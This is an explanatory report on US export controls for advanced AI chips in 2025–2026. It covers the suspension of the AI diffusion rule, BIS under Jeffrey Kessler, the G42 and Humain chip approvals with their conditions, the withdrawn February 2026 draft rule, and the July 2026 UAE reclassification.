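# What replaced the AI diffusion rule: chip deals and export licensing under Jeffrey Kessler, 2025–2026

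## The AI diffusion rule and its suspension in May 2025

The AI diffusion rule was a US export regulation, issued in the last days of the Biden administration in January 2025, that would have required a license to send advanced AI chips to almost any country. It would also have capped how many chips most countries could buy and placed export controls on some trained AI models. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but on May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and promised a simpler one. Over the next eighteen months, the administration issued no general replacement and instead decided country by country and license by license which foreign buyers could get the chips.

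The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which determine which goods, software and technology need an export license. The EAR also cover AI chips that foreign factories make with American technology, a group that includes nearly all the leading ones.

Chips are convenient to control because training a large AI model takes thousands of them running for months, and because they have to be physically shipped, unlike ideas or code. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed the first controls in October 2022, against China. According to the text of the diffusion rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS had concluded that Chinese military and intelligence services would use advanced AI for weapons design, faster battlefield decisions and mass surveillance. A year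 later, in rules that took effect in November 2023, it extended the license requirement to most countries in three of the EAR's Country Groups: D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (arms embargoes, China included). It also began to require licenses for companies with headquarters or a parent in D:5 countries, wherever they took delivery.

### How the rule would have worked

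BIS sorted countries into three groups, commonly called tiers. The top tier consisted of the United States and eighteen close partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally keep buying chips without a license if they certified that they would not pass the chips to outsiders or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a frontier model. BIS kept its existing policy of refusing almost every license application for the bottom tier, which consisted of the D:5 countries and Macau. Every other country, from Poland and Portugal to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, fell into a new middle tier, where BIS would ration large purchases.

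The rule set its limits on chips in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip when BIS was drafting the rule, has a TPP of about 15,800. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts the basic country cap at roughly 50,000 high-end chips, and the same ratio of TPP to chips can be used to convert the other limits into chip counts.

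| Route for buyers in the middle tier | Limit in TPP | Roughly, in H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small orders, no license | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Licenses under the country cap | 790 million per country, 2025–2027 | 50,000 |
| Country cap with a government-to-government assurance | up to 1.58 billion per country | 100,000 |
| National validated end user | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027, per company per country | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

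The country cap applied to all three years combined. BIS would presume approval for exports below the cap and refuse those above it. Because the cap measured total computing power rather than the number of chips, newer and faster chips would have used it up sooner. A government could get its cap raised, up to double, by giving Washington assurances about how it would protect the chips.

A country could still end up with far more chips than its cap allowed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* that chips going to "validated end users" would not count against the host country's cap. These were data center operators that BIS had vetted in advance and that could then receive chips without a separate license each time. Several could operate in one country, each with its own allowance, which BIS had set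 to stay about twelve months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. Companies from the top tier could apply for a "universal" version of the status and build almost anywhere, if they placed no more than 25 percent of their computing power outside the top tier and no more than 7 percent in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

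In exchange for the status, operators had to meet FedRAMP High, the federal government's strictest general standard for cloud services, and have an outside assessor attest to it every year. They had to have no windows in the server core, and either round-the-clock guards or an intrusion alarm with a fifteen-minute response. They had to screen staff for past work with Chinese government, military or intelligence bodies, remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from their supply chains, track shipments in transit, and report the location of every controlled chip to BIS twice a year. National operators also needed an arrangement between their own government and the US government, so the diffusion rule already included the kind of agreement that became the main instrument of policy after May 2025.

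The other half of the rule covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. BIS required a license to export the weights of any unpublished model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with a presumption of denial for destinations outside the top tier. It argued that a thief who copies the weights once has the whole model, and that the copies can't be recovered. Companies from the top tier could store such weights in most other countries if they met the security conditions. BIS exempted published ("open-weight") models entirely, along with any closed model less capable than the best open one. The rule put no new limits on foreign customers' use of American models over the internet.

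### The case for it and the case against

BIS gave two reasons for so large a scheme. The first was diversion, the movement of chips from an approved buyer to a forbidden one. Press reports had identified Chinese companies that bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no license was necessary, and a worldwide requirement would at least have let officials see where the chips were going. The second reason, which explains the caps, was that BIS wanted low-risk countries to host the clusters large enough to train frontier models, and wanted time to study the dangers of each generation of models before the biggest ones spread. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) quotes Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo describing the purpose as keeping the most advanced AI technology away from foreign adversaries.

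The caps drew the most criticism. In an April 30, 2025 letter (Rep. McCormick's office, 2025), Republican congressmen Rich McCormick and Scott Franklin complained that the middle tier included NATO allies and EU members. They warned that buyers in that tier would turn to China, as many countries had done for 5G networks. They counted more than 150 countries in the tier, while most others said about 120. At a May 8 Senate hearing covered by MeriTalk, Senator Ted Cruz likewise said that the rule would have handed key markets to China. Nvidia had called the rule a "sweeping overreach" in January.

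Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, made a narrower and I think better point at the same hearing.

He supported the controls that kept chips from being diverted. He objected only to the limits on quantity, because they signaled to some 120 nations that they could not count on American suppliers for what they were coming to treat as infrastructure. The separate allowances for validated operators partly answer this objection, since they could have put hundreds of thousands of chips in a country. But those chips would have been in data centers whose owners answered to BIS, and a government planning ten years ahead had no figures beyond 2027. The prediction about China is harder to judge, because the rule never bound anyone long enough for buyers to switch suppliers.

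The other complaint was that the rule was burdensome. A license application required a firm purchase order, and the license would normally have expired after a year. BIS expected only about 800 additional filings, a modest number for a rule with worldwide reach, but that figure doesn't account for the cost to an operator of rebuilding a data center to meet the security standard.

### Kessler and the allies

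Jeffrey Kessler, a trade lawyer, had to decide what to do with the rule. He had served in the first Trump administration as Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Enforcement and Compliance, then returned to the law firm WilmerHale as a partner in 2021 (WilmerHale, 2025). The Senate confirmed him as Under Secretary for Industry and Security, the head of BIS, by 54 votes to 45 in March 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *Jeffrey Kessler Confirmed as DOC Under Secretary for Industry, Security*.

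In his written testimony to the Senate in February, Kessler called diplomacy and international cooperation an important element of effective export controls and said it was critical to engage with partners. He took a different tone when he spoke privately to his staff on March 27. A trade newsletter obtained a recording, which Export Compliance Daily's *US to Shun Export Control Dialogues, Seek ‘Massive’ Increase in China Penalties* quotes at length. Kessler put the American lead over China at about 18 to 36 months and said he would not spend 12 of those months in the Trade and Technology Council (TTC), the forum where Washington and the EU coordinated such policies. "The TTC is like a curse word," he told his staff. He said BIS would work out which controls it wanted from an ally and then get them, with one plan in case the ally agreed and another in case it did not.

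He also wanted a "massive" increase in enforcement against Chinese companies, and he told staff to discuss little with exporters beyond pending license applications. That instruction mattered more once BIS began making policy mainly through licenses, because exporters depend on talking with staff to learn what BIS will accept.

Four Democrats objected within days, as Export Compliance Daily's *Democratic Lawmakers Fear BIS Will Harm Export Controls by Cutting Consultations* reported. Representative Gregory Meeks said that bullying partners while hitting them with tariffs would fail and leave the United States with unilateral controls that eliminate American jobs without constraining China. Senator Mark Warner made much the same argument. Senator Andy Kim and Representative Grace Meng defended the TTC, and Meng warned that uncoordinated policies would open security gaps. Their criticism is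 strongest on chipmaking machinery, where Japan and the Netherlands have to impose their own controls. Washington needs allies less for controls on the chips themselves, because the EAR already cover them, but it still needs foreign governments to help track where the chips go.

### The announcement of May 13

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had said the week before that it would scrap the rule as "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and bring in a much simpler one. Its formal announcement, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), added that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status." Kessler told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. He promised to share American AI technology with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries.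 BIS said it would issue a regulation formalizing the rescission and later a replacement rule, but gave no date for either.

The May 2025 "rescission" stopped enforcement of the AI diffusion rule but left its text in the EAR. The Government Accountability Office later ruled on the suspension, and BIS did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026. The scope of the suspension was also a little unclear at first. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* pointed out that BIS had not specifically addressed the controls on model weights.

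On the same day BIS issued three guidance documents, all of them aimed at China.

The policy statement on AI training dealt with companies that supply or run computing power for others. The EAR have long required a license for any item, even an ordinary one, if the seller knows it will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in certain countries. BIS warned that training AI models for companies based in China or another D:5 country could lead to such uses. An exporter selling chips to a cloud provider in a third country therefore had to ask whether the provider would train models for Chinese customers and, if so, what the models were for. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter could not escape liability by deliberately avoiding the facts. BIS also threatened to put foreign companies that did such training on the Entity List,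 its list of restricted parties, even if they had broken no rule. But the statement did not ban renting chips to Chinese companies, and remote access remained a gap in the controls.

In its guidance on Chinese chips, BIS presumed that Chinese companies had designed or made advanced AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, in violation of American controls. Under General Prohibition 10, anyone who knowingly uses, buys, finances or services an item involved in a violation commits one too. According to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), BIS told companies to confirm with the supplier beforehand that the necessary authorizations existed, and made an exception only for obtaining a chip to analyze its capabilities. Critics of the diffusion rule had warned that frustrated buyers would go to Huawei, and BIS tried to make that choice legally risky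 for buyers in any country.

The diversion guidance was more practical, with eleven new warning signs and seven new checks on customers, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework*. The warning signs include a customer who began ordering advanced chips only after October 2022, a residential delivery address, and a website that differs between its English and other versions. BIS recommended finding out who ultimately owned a customer, and visiting data centers or sending an independent auditor. The guidance was not binding, but BIS said it could treat a lack of diligence as an aggravating factor in an enforcement case.

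### Which licenses buyers still needed

With the diffusion rule suspended, exporters went back to the rules of 2022 to 2024. Large orders from buyers in Poland or Portugal would again need no license, since neither country is in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5. But the UAE and Saudi Arabia are in group D:4, so chips for them had needed a license since November 2023 and still needed one on May 14, 2025, despite the suspension.

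The suspension removed the diffusion rule's numerical limits on chip exports. Under that rule, the UAE would have had a cap of about 50,000 H100s, or up to 100,000 with assurances from its government, plus a published schedule of allowances for vetted operators. The older rules contain no such limits. Kirkland & Ellis explained that under them, BIS generally presumed denial for D:5 countries and their companies and presumed approval for the rest, which included the Gulf states. BIS could approve any number of chips and set its own conditions on each license. That same week, President Trump visited the UAE, where the two governments announced an AI campus reportedly involving hundreds of thousands of advanced chips.

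## The UAE and Saudi chip deals of 2025 and the conditions on them

On May 13, 2025, as Trump began his Gulf tour in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia's new state AI company, Humain, announced plans to buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips. Two days later in Abu Dhabi, Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, presented plans for the largest AI campus outside the United States. Neither announcement came with export licenses. BIS approved chips for Humain and for G42, the UAE's state-backed AI company, six months later, and only for a small fraction of the planned quantities.

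### The Abu Dhabi agreement

The two governments called their agreement the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. Their published summaries include neither the signed text nor a number of chips. The Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a ten-square-mile campus with 5 gigawatts of data center capacity, beginning with 1 gigawatt. G42 would build it and American companies would help operate it. Commerce reserved the computing power for "hyperscalers" (the largest American cloud companies) and other approved cloud providers, and said the two governments would tighten checks on the identity of those companies' customers.

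The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) says the UAE promised in return to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, and to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, with strong protections against diversion. The White House also linked the agreement to the UAE's March pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) adds that a joint working group would start within 30 days.

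The chip numbers come from unnamed officials and other insiders. In a Reuters story carried by Malay Mail (2025), two sources described a draft deal that would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027, and possibly 2030. G42 would get 100,000 of them a year, and American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would get the rest for their own data centers in the UAE. One source said a working group would later settle the security requirements and the definition of an advanced chip.

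Before the trip, the United States had at one point planned to allow about 100,000 chips a year for the whole UAE, according to *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), a Bloomberg story on NDTV. Some Trump administration officials thought the United States had got too little in return for the increase, particularly on China, and that the May agreement lacked detailed security conditions.

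In *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) proposed benchmarks for judging the number of chips by what a buyer could do with them. They considered tens of thousands of chips over two to three years a manageable risk. More than about 400,000 H100-equivalents over two years would put Gulf companies on course for data centers of the size used to train frontier models. More than a million for a single company by 2027, which the administration was reportedly considering for G42, could be enough for the world's largest training cluster. The largest AI data center at the time, built by xAI, had around 200,000 H100s.

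### Humain's purchases

The Saudi chip deals were mostly company announcements. Nvidia (2025) said that Humain, a subsidiary of the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, would start with 18,000 GB300s and install several hundred thousand chips over five years, in data centers drawing up to 500 megawatts. Amazon's cloud division announced a joint investment of more than $5 billion with Humain.

In *U.S. AI Statecraft*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Chavez (2025) compared the main Gulf projects. Amazon would operate the cloud services in its Saudi project, while Humain would own and run the Nvidia data centers itself. As of October 2025, no announced agreement between the US and Saudi governments covered either project. Chavez judged that the Nvidia project gave the Saudi side the most autonomy and carried the highest risk of diverging from American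 interests.

In November, Humain expanded its plan to as many as 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, though Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* reports that some would go to sites in the United States.

### Six months of waiting

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick held up licenses for Nvidia's exports to the UAE because he wanted the country to finalize its American investments first, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang frustrated by UAE AI chip delay, claims report*. The delay frustrated Huang and some administration officials. A White House spokesman replied that Lutnick and David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, were "working diligently to get deals done."

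By October, according to NDTV, the UAE was to match its chip shipments dollar for dollar with investment in the United States, and the timing of licenses depended partly on its investment plans. In May, the White House had described the match in terms of data center size and power. Under the draft that Reuters reported, G42 would build a similar facility in the United States for each one in the UAE. Without a published text, it is hard to say which version, if any, is binding.

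American cloud companies got their licenses first. Microsoft (2025) said that in September BIS approved its applications for GB300s with the combined computing power of 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. That is roughly 19,000 H100s by the TPP measure. Microsoft had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE under Biden-era licenses, so its permitted total nearly quadrupled. BIS also approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia exports for American customers in the UAE, including Oracle, but none for G42. Microsoft's Brad Smith, who also sits on G42's board, told Semafor that Microsoft had been close to running out of computing capacity in the country (*Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access*, 2025).

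While the Gulf companies waited, Trump signed an executive order in July 2025 on exporting the American "AI technology stack", the chips, cloud services, models and applications that make up an AI system. It created an American AI Exports program to promote packages of these products abroad, with diplomatic and financial help from the government. Chavez saw the order as a step from one-off deals toward a more systematic policy. But he pointed out that it gave no agency the job of monitoring how buyers used the exported systems and left most oversight questions open. The order did not replace export licensing, so G42 and Humain still needed BIS approval for their chips.

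That approval came on November 19, while the Saudi crown prince was visiting Washington. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed each company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, the most advanced chips Nvidia was offering. Reuters estimated that 35,000 of these chips were worth about $1 billion (*US authorizes export of advanced American semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE*, Business Recorder, 2025). Earlier that month, Trump had told CBS that no country except the United States would get the most advanced chips (Fortune, 2025).

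### How large the approvals were

Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) equates 35,000 of these chips with a data center of about 100 megawatts in each country. Soliman's memo for the Middle East Institute, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026), uses a ratio of 500,000 chips per gigawatt, which would put each data center at 70 megawatts. The table applies both ratios to the plans.

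| | Chips | Power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved for G42, November 2025 | 35,000 | 70–100 MW |
| Approved for Humain, November 2025 | 35,000 | 70–100 MW |
| G42's reported share, per year | 100,000 | 200–290 MW |
| Reported UAE total, per year | 500,000 | 1–1.4 GW |
| Humain's plan over three years, including US sites | 600,000 | 1.2–1.7 GW |
| Full Abu Dhabi campus | 1.75–2.5 million | 5 GW |

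The chips approved for G42 were about a third of its reported share for one year, and would use 2 percent or less of the power planned for the campus. At 500,000 chips a year, filling the campus would take between three and a half and five years. By July 2026 G42 had received only a "first batch" of unstated size, according to Just Security. Humain had received at least some chips in December 2025.

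The approvals were also fairly modest by the standards of the rule that Trump had suspended. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy count a GB200, the GB300's predecessor, as about 2.5 H100s. At that ratio, each company could buy around 87,500 H100-equivalents, more than the diffusion rule's basic cap for a whole country but far below the 320,000 that a single vetted operator could have reached by 2027. The 500,000 chips a year would have far exceeded both limits, at about 1.25 million H100-equivalents annually.

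By the same price estimate, half a million chips a year would cost about $14 billion, so ten years of dollar-for-dollar matching investment would come to roughly a tenth of the $1.4 trillion pledge. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had warned in May that such pledges often include projects already under way, and that trading large quantities of chips for them would be a mistake.

### What the licenses require

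Commerce said only that the companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and that BIS was "engaging" with them about these, which suggests some details were still open when it announced the approvals. People familiar with the deals would not describe the conditions to Bloomberg's Mackenzie Hawkins for the article *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*. In January 2026, Soliman, who supports the deals, urged Commerce to publish the requirements so that chipmakers and data center operators would know what to build for.

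Chavez expected the licenses to prohibit Chinese technology and personnel, and to require activity logs, audits and American inspection rights. Just Security reports that export licenses limited Chinese companies' remote access to data centers in the UAE, which the general rules did not restrict. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, the UAE's ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba (2025), promised a "Regulated Technology Environment" in which approved Emirati organizations would face regular audits, outside validation and oversight by both governments.

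The best-documented model for these conditions is older than the May deals. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the two companies signed a binding security agreement after consulting both governments. Under its main terms, as Chavez describes them, G42 would screen customers to exclude Chinese entities, a joint committee would review compliance every quarter, and Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. Microsoft runs its own cloud inside G42's buildings, under license conditions that restrict who may use the chips. But the agreement appears to cover only the part that Microsoft operates.

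Lutnick told lawmakers a few weeks after the trip that allies could buy AI chips "provided they're run by an approved American data center operator," and that an approved American company would also have to run the cloud. Commerce did not mention such a condition when it approved the sales to G42 and Humain. If it applied, it would have considerably changed Humain's plan to run its own data centers.

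The exporter holds the license and must tell the buyer in writing which conditions apply to the buyer. It may also have to get the buyer's written acknowledgment. The EAR still cover the chips after they leave the United States, so a buyer that breaks a condition or resells the chips without permission violates American law. BIS can then seek fines, revoke the license or put the buyer on the Entity List, though collecting a fine from a company owned by a foreign state would be difficult.

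The threat of refusing the next license probably matters more in practice. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy call this the government's strongest tool, since AI chips need replacing after three to five years and a buyer with large plans will keep needing more. A small first approval preserves that leverage. But the leverage lasts only as long as the license requirement, which BIS lifted for the UAE in July 2026.

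Chavez also describes a problem he calls drift. An operator could add a few thousand chips, then more power, then another building, with each step legal on its own, until the site was far larger than anything American officials had assessed. Revoking a license at that point would be expensive, and the damage would already be done.

### Diversion and remote access

Eight Senate Democrats (2025), including Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Schumer, objected to the deals on May 19. They wanted guardrails to stop the UAE and Saudi Arabia from passing the technology to China or Russia, and noted that both countries had worked with Huawei and held joint exercises with the Chinese military. A source had told Reuters in February that organized smugglers were moving AI chips to China from countries including the UAE, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*.

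Sacks thought the fear of smuggling was overblown. In remarks reported by Alper (2025) in *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled*, he said people talked as if smugglers could carry the chips in a briefcase, when they came in server racks eight feet tall and weighing two tons. "They don't walk out doors," he said, adding that it was easy to verify that they were where they should be. He also said the Gulf partners would honor their security agreement (The National, 2025).

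His argument is reasonable for a working data center full of GB300 racks, but someone still has to do the verifying, so the unpublished reporting and inspection terms matter a great deal. The argument is weaker for smaller servers, or for shipments that a middleman redirects before they reach a data center.

A Chinese company could also rent the chips remotely, without moving them. The Senate Democrats warned that the Chinese military could gain access to Gulf data centers and use them to train models that threatened American troops. The administration's answer was to screen customers and rely on American operators. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted licenses to forbid Chinese customers from training advanced models remotely or using the chips for military or intelligence work. They opposed a complete ban because Chinese customers' dependence on foreign cloud services gives Washington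 some influence, and because a ban could splinter the internet further. They also conceded that American companies have limited knowledge of what their customers do with rented chips. Screening would therefore catch an openly Chinese customer more reliably than one using a front company elsewhere.

### Stolen models and computing abroad

A data center that serves a frontier model normally has to hold a copy of the model's weights. Chavez lists the exposure of those weights among the risks of any overseas deployment, along with diversion and access through intermediaries. He thinks safeguards could reduce such leakage but probably not eliminate it. He still prefers accepting and managing the risk to leaving the market to China.

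Lutnick answered general concerns about security by saying that American companies would run the data centers and that the agreement contained strong guarantees. Having American companies run the data centers is a reasonable protection for model weights, since a company such as Microsoft can control the machines on which it stores a model. Microsoft and G42 had also considered a "vault within a vault" to separate the chips and weights physically from the rest of the site. These protections help little where a Gulf company runs the machines itself. Sacks's remarks about heavy racks do not apply to weights, which a thief can copy over a network.

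The fourth objection had bipartisan support. On July 31, Warren and Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, wrote to Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio about the promised replacement for the diffusion rule. Warren and Rounds (2025) agreed that the old rule was too complicated, but wanted the new one to retain its incentives for companies to keep most of the computing power they use for frontier training in the United States, and its strong security requirements for data centers abroad. Otherwise, they argued, foreign subsidies could draw the industry overseas, as had happened with semiconductors, whose American share of world production fell from 37 percent in 1990 to 12 percent. By then the administration was considering whether to write a replacement at all, according to The Hill's *Bipartisan senators push for Trump to keep portions of Biden-era AI rule*.

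The administration could point to the UAE's promise to match its data centers with American ones. Sacks also said that American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of the advanced chips in the UAE. That would settle who controls the chips, but the two senators were worried about where the chips would be. The matching promise includes nothing like the diffusion rule's 7 percent limit per country. Still, 35,000 chips in each country would hardly shift the center of the industry, so the senators' objection applies mainly to the full plans.

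### The argument about Huawei

Sacks argued more broadly that refusing to sell chips to the Gulf would be worse than any of these risks. He said the Biden restrictions would push the region "into the arms of China," and that if Huawei's AI chips were everywhere in five years, "that means we lost." After the first licenses, he said Trump's policy boxed China out of the Middle East. By March 2026, he was calling the decision to sell to the UAE a turning point in making American technology the standard (Combs, 2026, *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*).

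The evidence that Huawei could have filled the gap in 2025 is thin. Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered potential Emirati customers a few thousand older Ascend 910B chips, plus remote access to better systems in China, and had attracted little interest. Some Trump officials took the small offer as a sign that Huawei could not really compete. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, published a related argument that China could not make enough AI chips for itself, so any it sent to the Gulf would reduce its own supply. Sacks was looking five years ahead, when Huawei might have more to sell, which makes his worry harder to dismiss. But that worry is a better argument for selling chips to the Gulf than for selling any particular number or leaving the security terms until later.

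### The cryptocurrency stake

Critics also alleged a conflict of interest. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who chairs G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president. Just Security reports that, before Commerce approved the chips for G42, he bought a half-billion-dollar stake in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency firm founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. The Senate Democrats had already complained in May 2025 that Gulf funds were buying the Trump family's cryptocurrencies, and that the real benefits of the deals seemed to be going to Trump personally.

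Warren and fellow Democratic senator Elissa Slotkin later asked the State Department's inspector general to investigate senior officials' role in promoting the chip sales. Middle East Eye's *State Department watchdog asked to investigate senior Trump officials* says they wanted him to examine Witkoff's and Sacks's financial ties to Tahnoon's company, and that his office acknowledged the request. The White House has generally answered questions about the family's businesses by saying that Trump's children manage his assets in a trust and that there is no conflict of interest.

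The order of events does not prove that the licenses were granted in return for the investment. Lutnick kept G42 waiting for months, and BIS then approved about a third of the yearly number of chips in the draft deal. But Commerce had not published the conditions that an official would have needed to cite to show that the decision rested on security grounds.

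## The draft global rule and the UAE's new status, February to July 2026

On February 26, 2026, the Commerce Department sent out for review a draft global rule based on the Gulf deals. It withdrew the draft fifteen days later. On July 10, BIS changed the rules for only one country, the UAE, letting its government and ten named companies buy advanced AI chips without a license.

### The February draft

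The draft was 129 pages long and was BIS's sixth attempt, according to Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026). Lutnick had to sign off before it could go to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which collects other agencies' comments on planned rules. Bloomberg Law's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that companies would have needed American permission for virtually all AI chip exports, to any country. Reuters reporters Alper and Nellis saw a document with the main terms, which were stricter for larger orders.

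| Number of chips | Terms under discussion |
| --- | --- |
| Under 1,000 | License, with an exemption if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer ran software that kept them from joining a larger cluster |
| Up to 100,000 | Government-to-government assurances |
| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits by US export control officials |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in US AI data centers, or security guarantees, by the buyer's country |

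The software condition was presumably there to stop a buyer from combining many small exempt orders into one large training cluster.

The draft would have changed little for the 35,000 chips that BIS had approved for Humain, because it called for Saudi government assurances that the Trump administration had already required. It would have changed much more for a German company ordering the same number. That company needed no license under the rules then in force, and under the diffusion rule it could have avoided one by certifying how it would use the chips. Under the draft, it would have needed both a license and assurances from the German government.

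The UAE's reported 500,000 chips a year would have been far above the highest threshold. Abu Dhabi had already promised to match its data centers with American ones and could have offered that again. But the reported terms include no ratio of investment to chips, so each government would have had to negotiate how much to invest. It is also unclear whether BIS meant to count chips by company, by site or by country. If it counted by company, G42's reported share of 100,000 a year would have needed only assurances in the first year.

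The draft was therefore stricter than the diffusion rule toward close allies and probably looser on quantity, since the reported terms had no fixed ceiling. If BIS was counting in GB300s, the 200,000 threshold equaled about 500,000 H100s, ten times the diffusion rule's basic country cap. The draft also had no controls on model weights.

Saif Khan, a national security official under Biden, told Alper and Nellis that such a rule could help prevent chips from being diverted to China and make the largest AI clusters more secure. But he thought the license requirements were too broad, and that their worldwide reach suggested the administration cared more about gaining leverage over allies than about security. The investment condition supports his suspicion. A new data center in Texas would not keep chips in Abu Dhabi from reaching China, although it would help with the separate worry that the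 industry might move abroad.

### Withdrawal and the licensing backlog

At least some White House officials disliked the draft. A senior official told Axios that it did not reflect what Trump had said about export controls or his wish to promote American AI abroad. An industry source called it "diffusion 2.0." The Commerce Department rejected that comparison on March 5, calling the Biden framework "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous." It said officials were discussing how to formalize the approach they had taken in the Gulf.

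According to Axios, OMB had until March 12 to return the other agencies' comments. Commerce withdrew the draft on March 13. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) noted that OMB's website gave no reason, and a US official told Karen Freifeld of Reuters only that the rule "was always a draft and remains a draft." A former official thought the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement inside the administration. That is the most likely explanation given what the White House had told Axios the week before, but no serving official confirmed it.

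BIS continued to decide licenses case by case. Nazak Nikakhtar, who performed the under secretary's duties during Trump's first term, considered this better than country caps. She told Bloomberg that Kessler's confidential conditions for Saudi Arabia and the UAE were more stringent, and that the approach "threaded the needle in such a beautiful way."

It also took a lot of staff time, and BIS was losing staff. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation in Transport Topics, found that BIS had shrunk by 101 employees, or 19 percent, since 2024. Kessler insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license, which his predecessors had rarely done, and told companies that complained about delays to call him. In the first half of 2025, semiconductor companies waited an average of 76 days for licenses to ship to allies such as Canada and Japan, compared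 with an average of 38 days for all licenses in fiscal 2023. A person familiar with BIS's operations denied that tighter control had caused a backlog, and attributed the drop in processed licenses partly to a 43-day government shutdown and a 15 percent fall in applications. But the shutdown came in the autumn, so it can't explain the long waits in the first half of the year. In his July 14 testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) asked Congress to raise the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. That would pay for 370 more enforcement positions, but he requested only 38 for the technical experts who help with licensing decisions. In a July 29 letter to Kessler and Lutnick, Elizabeth Warren (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) put the average wait in 2025 at 62 days and the number of processed licenses at 30,500, a fifth below the 2019–2023 average, and asked whether Kessler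 was reviewing applications himself.

### The UAE rule of July 10

In the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, BIS moved the UAE from groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons concerns) and D:4 (missile technology) to A:5, which includes close American partners. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the UAE became the only member of A:5 outside the multilateral export control regimes, in which governments coordinate their controls on sensitive goods.

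Chip exports to the UAE had needed licenses because the country was in D:4, so the move alone would have let almost every buyer there get chips without one. BIS therefore added a separate license requirement for the UAE, exempting only transactions in which the final recipient and every end user are on a new list of approved entities.

The list also determines who can use License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA). It lets exporters ship certain military items, satellites and other sensitive goods without an individual license if they meet certification and recordkeeping conditions.

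| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips without a license | STA | Approval expires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | No set date |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | No set date |
| Everyone else | No | No | Not applicable |

The first category is narrower than it looks, because BIS excluded state-owned corporations and government contractors.

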